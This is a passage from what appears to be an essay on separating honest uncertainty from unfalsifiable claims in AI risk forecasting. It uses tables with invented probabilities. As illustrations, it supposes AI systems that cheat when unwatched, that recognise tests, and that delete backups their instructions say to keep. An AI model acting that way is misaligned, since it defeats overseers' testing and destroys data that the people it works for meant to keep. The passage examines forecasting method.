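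**Forecasts for different conditions.** The test that Olszewski and Sandroni designed to resist guessing depends partly on what a theory predicts about events that don't occur. Conditional forecasts record some of these predictions in advance. For example, a forecaster might state how often a system will cheat when it knows that people are watching and when it doesn't. Other people add a condition only after a prediction fails. Some parapsychologists, for instance, explain failed experiments by saying that sceptical observers give off a force that cancels psychic powers. If they had predicted results with and without sceptics in the room, the idea would have been testable.

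Whitmeyer and Zhang's expert differs from the charlatan because she knows which study would help her. Someone who is deeply uncertain about AI should likewise be able to name an experiment, say how each result would change their forecast, and then change it accordingly. Someone whose credal set is vacuous can't do this, because no result would narrow it. Some defenders of alternative medicine reject the whole method of testing. They argue that every patient is unique, so no trial that groups patients together can count against a treatment. The equivalent in AI is to say that each new system is so different that we can learn nothing about it from earlier ones. Someone could sincerely believe this, but they must then also give up any evidence from earlier systems that seems to support their side.

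A forecaster should say whose numbers differ from hers and which results would favour them, because a comparative test needs two forecasts. An evasive forecaster explains the rival's motives instead. Freud wrote that people rejected psychoanalysis because of the very repressions it described, which turned each critic into further evidence for it. People who worry about AI sometimes say that their critics are protecting their salaries, and critics sometimes say that the worriers enjoy feeling important. Either claim may be true of someone, but neither provides a number that can be scored against the results.

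One sign of evasive content is a track record that leaves out failures. A verification contract fails to deter the ignorant because they lose nothing by being wrong, and a forecaster who reports only her successes also loses nothing. Boudry retells the case of a water diviner who left his failures out of his success rate because "when I fail, the powers aren't working at that time".

Someone who holds a theory may still explain a failed prediction. When Uranus did not move as Newton's laws predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and then found Neptune. Boudry (2013), in *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, argues that an excuse is ad hoc when nothing limits its use and people invoke it only when they need it. His example is an astrologer who, after his predictions from a birth date fail, says that the position of the stars at conception matters too. The astrologer never mentions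 conception when his predictions succeed.

Boudry is therefore less strict than Sober, who asked for independent support for assumptions about a designer. Boudry allows someone to infer a designer's aims from what it made, if the same aims explain many other things and aren't tailored to each observation. By this standard, a pessimist may propose an aim behind one strange act by an AI system, but she then has to apply that aim to the system's other behaviour, even where doing so is inconvenient for her.

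### "Advanced models may behave in unexpected and dangerous ways"

Almost everyone in the debate about AI would accept this sentence, because "may" is compatible with any probability above zero. It could express either deep uncertainty or nothing at all, depending on what the speaker would add if pressed.

An evasive speaker might continue: "Advanced models are dangerous in ways that nobody can foresee. If tests find something, that confirms it. If they find nothing, the models have recognised the tests, or the danger is one that tests can't detect. If developers fix a problem, they have only hidden a deeper one." Every result supports this version, and the speaker names no probability, no testable condition and no rival who might do better.

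As an example of honest uncertainty, suppose testers plan to give the next leading model 1,000 simulated office jobs, each of which it can finish only by deleting backups that its instructions tell it to keep. Ruth does not know what the model will do, but she gives probabilities for how often it will delete the backups and says how the results of a 50-job trial on an early version would change those probabilities. The numbers are invented for illustration.

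| Jobs in which the model deletes the backups | Ruth now | If the early version does so at least once | If the early version never does | An optimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40% | 10% | 70% | 80% |
| 1–5% | 35% | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| 5–20% | 20% | 36% | 4% | 4% |
| Over 20% | 5% | 9% | 1% | 1% |

Ruth's forecast is wide, with an entropy of 1.74 bits out of a possible 2, but each of her columns adds up to 100%. She thinks the early version is equally likely to pass or fail the trial, and her two conditional forecasts average to her present one, as the conservation of expected evidence requires. She expects the trial to reduce her entropy to about 1.40 bits. If the model deletes the backups in under 1% of jobs, she will score 1 bit lower than the optimist. She will score 1.2 bits higher than him if it does so in 1–5% of jobs, and 2.3 bits higher if it does so in more than 5%.

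She should also publish how accurate her last forecast was. If she expected the previous model to delete backups in 5–20% of jobs and it did so in 2%, readers need to know that before they trust her new table.

The table covers "dangerous" but not "unexpected", which depends on whose expectations are meant. The developers could state theirs before release by publishing a range for each of 50 safety measurements, with 90% confidence that the result will fall inside. If they are calibrated, about five results will fall outside. Ruth could then make a definite claim about surprises without predicting any particular one. She might say that the developers understand their model less well than they think, and give each result a 30% chance of falling outside its range. Assuming that the measurements are independent, she beats the developers by 11 bits if 15 results fall outside, and loses by 8 if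 only five do.

### "Problems will be fixed as they appear"

The optimists' sentence leaves open what counts as a problem, how soon a fix should come and whether the fix has to last, though the word "will" makes it sound firmer.

The evasive version could read: "Developers will fix problems as they appear. If a problem persists, it can't be serious, or the fix is still coming. If something goes badly wrong, people will learn from it, and the next model will be better." Problems that nobody has noticed don't count either, since they have not yet appeared. As with the pessimist's version, no sequence of events could count against this claim.

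An honest optimist could ask independent evaluators to keep a public list of problems. He might count a problem as fixed if, in tests the developer has not seen, it becomes at least 90% rarer within six months and stays that rare for another six. He expects evaluators to reproduce two thirds of the problems on demand and the rest to appear only occasionally. His forecasts, again invented, differ between these two kinds of problem.

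| Result after a year | All problems | Problems that evaluators can reproduce | Problems that show up now and then | A pessimist on all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 55% | 70% | 25% | 20% |
| Partly fixed, or fixed and then back | 30% | 22% | 46% | 40% |
| No better | 15% | 8% | 29% | 40% |

This optimist admits that nearly half of all problems will outlast the year, which is much less comforting than the original sentence, but evidence can now favor his forecast over the pessimist's. If developers fix 11 of the first 20 problems, partly fix six and fail with three, the results favor the optimist's forecast by 9 bits. If they fix four, partly fix eight and fail with eight, the results favor the pessimist's by 9 bits. The evidence would be weaker than these figures suggest if one new training technique had fixed several problems at once.

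He can say what would narrow his range, such as a study of whether evaluators could learn to reproduce the problems that now show up only occasionally. He could also follow Al-Najjar and colleagues and name a date by which he will have seen enough problems to predict the share that developers will fix.

The phrase "as they appear" should have its own forecast. Evaluators could check each model a year after release and count the serious problems that were present at release but went unreported for the first six months. An optimist who expects few such problems should say how many. If he thinks late discoveries don't matter, he should say so before any occur.

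### Who fails the signs unfairly

A charlatan could show several of these signs. He could copy past frequencies into a table, check that the columns add up, and name an optimist or pessimist he disagrees with. His forecast might even score quite well, because past frequencies contain information. He would have more trouble with the evidence that is supposed to narrow his range, since he would have to obtain it, interpret it, and then forecast better than people who had only the past frequencies.

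An honest expert can also fail some of these signs. Suppose a tester with years of experience with AI systems feels that something is wrong with a new one, but can't put a percentage on it, doesn't know how her opinion would change under different conditions and has never thought about what a rival would predict. She fails the signs that require probabilities, conditional forecasts and a stated rival. People who think their evidence supports only a range of probabilities will also fail the strictest form of the first sign, even if they have thought about it carefully.

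She can still admit when she has been wrong, and she may be able to say what she would look at next, even if it is only "let me use it for another day". That may be enough to make her an expert by Whitmeyer and Zhang's definition. A listener can help by asking easier questions, such as which of two results she would rather bet on.

Someone could also test her without asking for probabilities. They could show her 20 pairs of models with the names hidden, let her work with each pair for an hour, and ask her which of the two will break more rules in a later test. If she were only guessing, she would have about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right.
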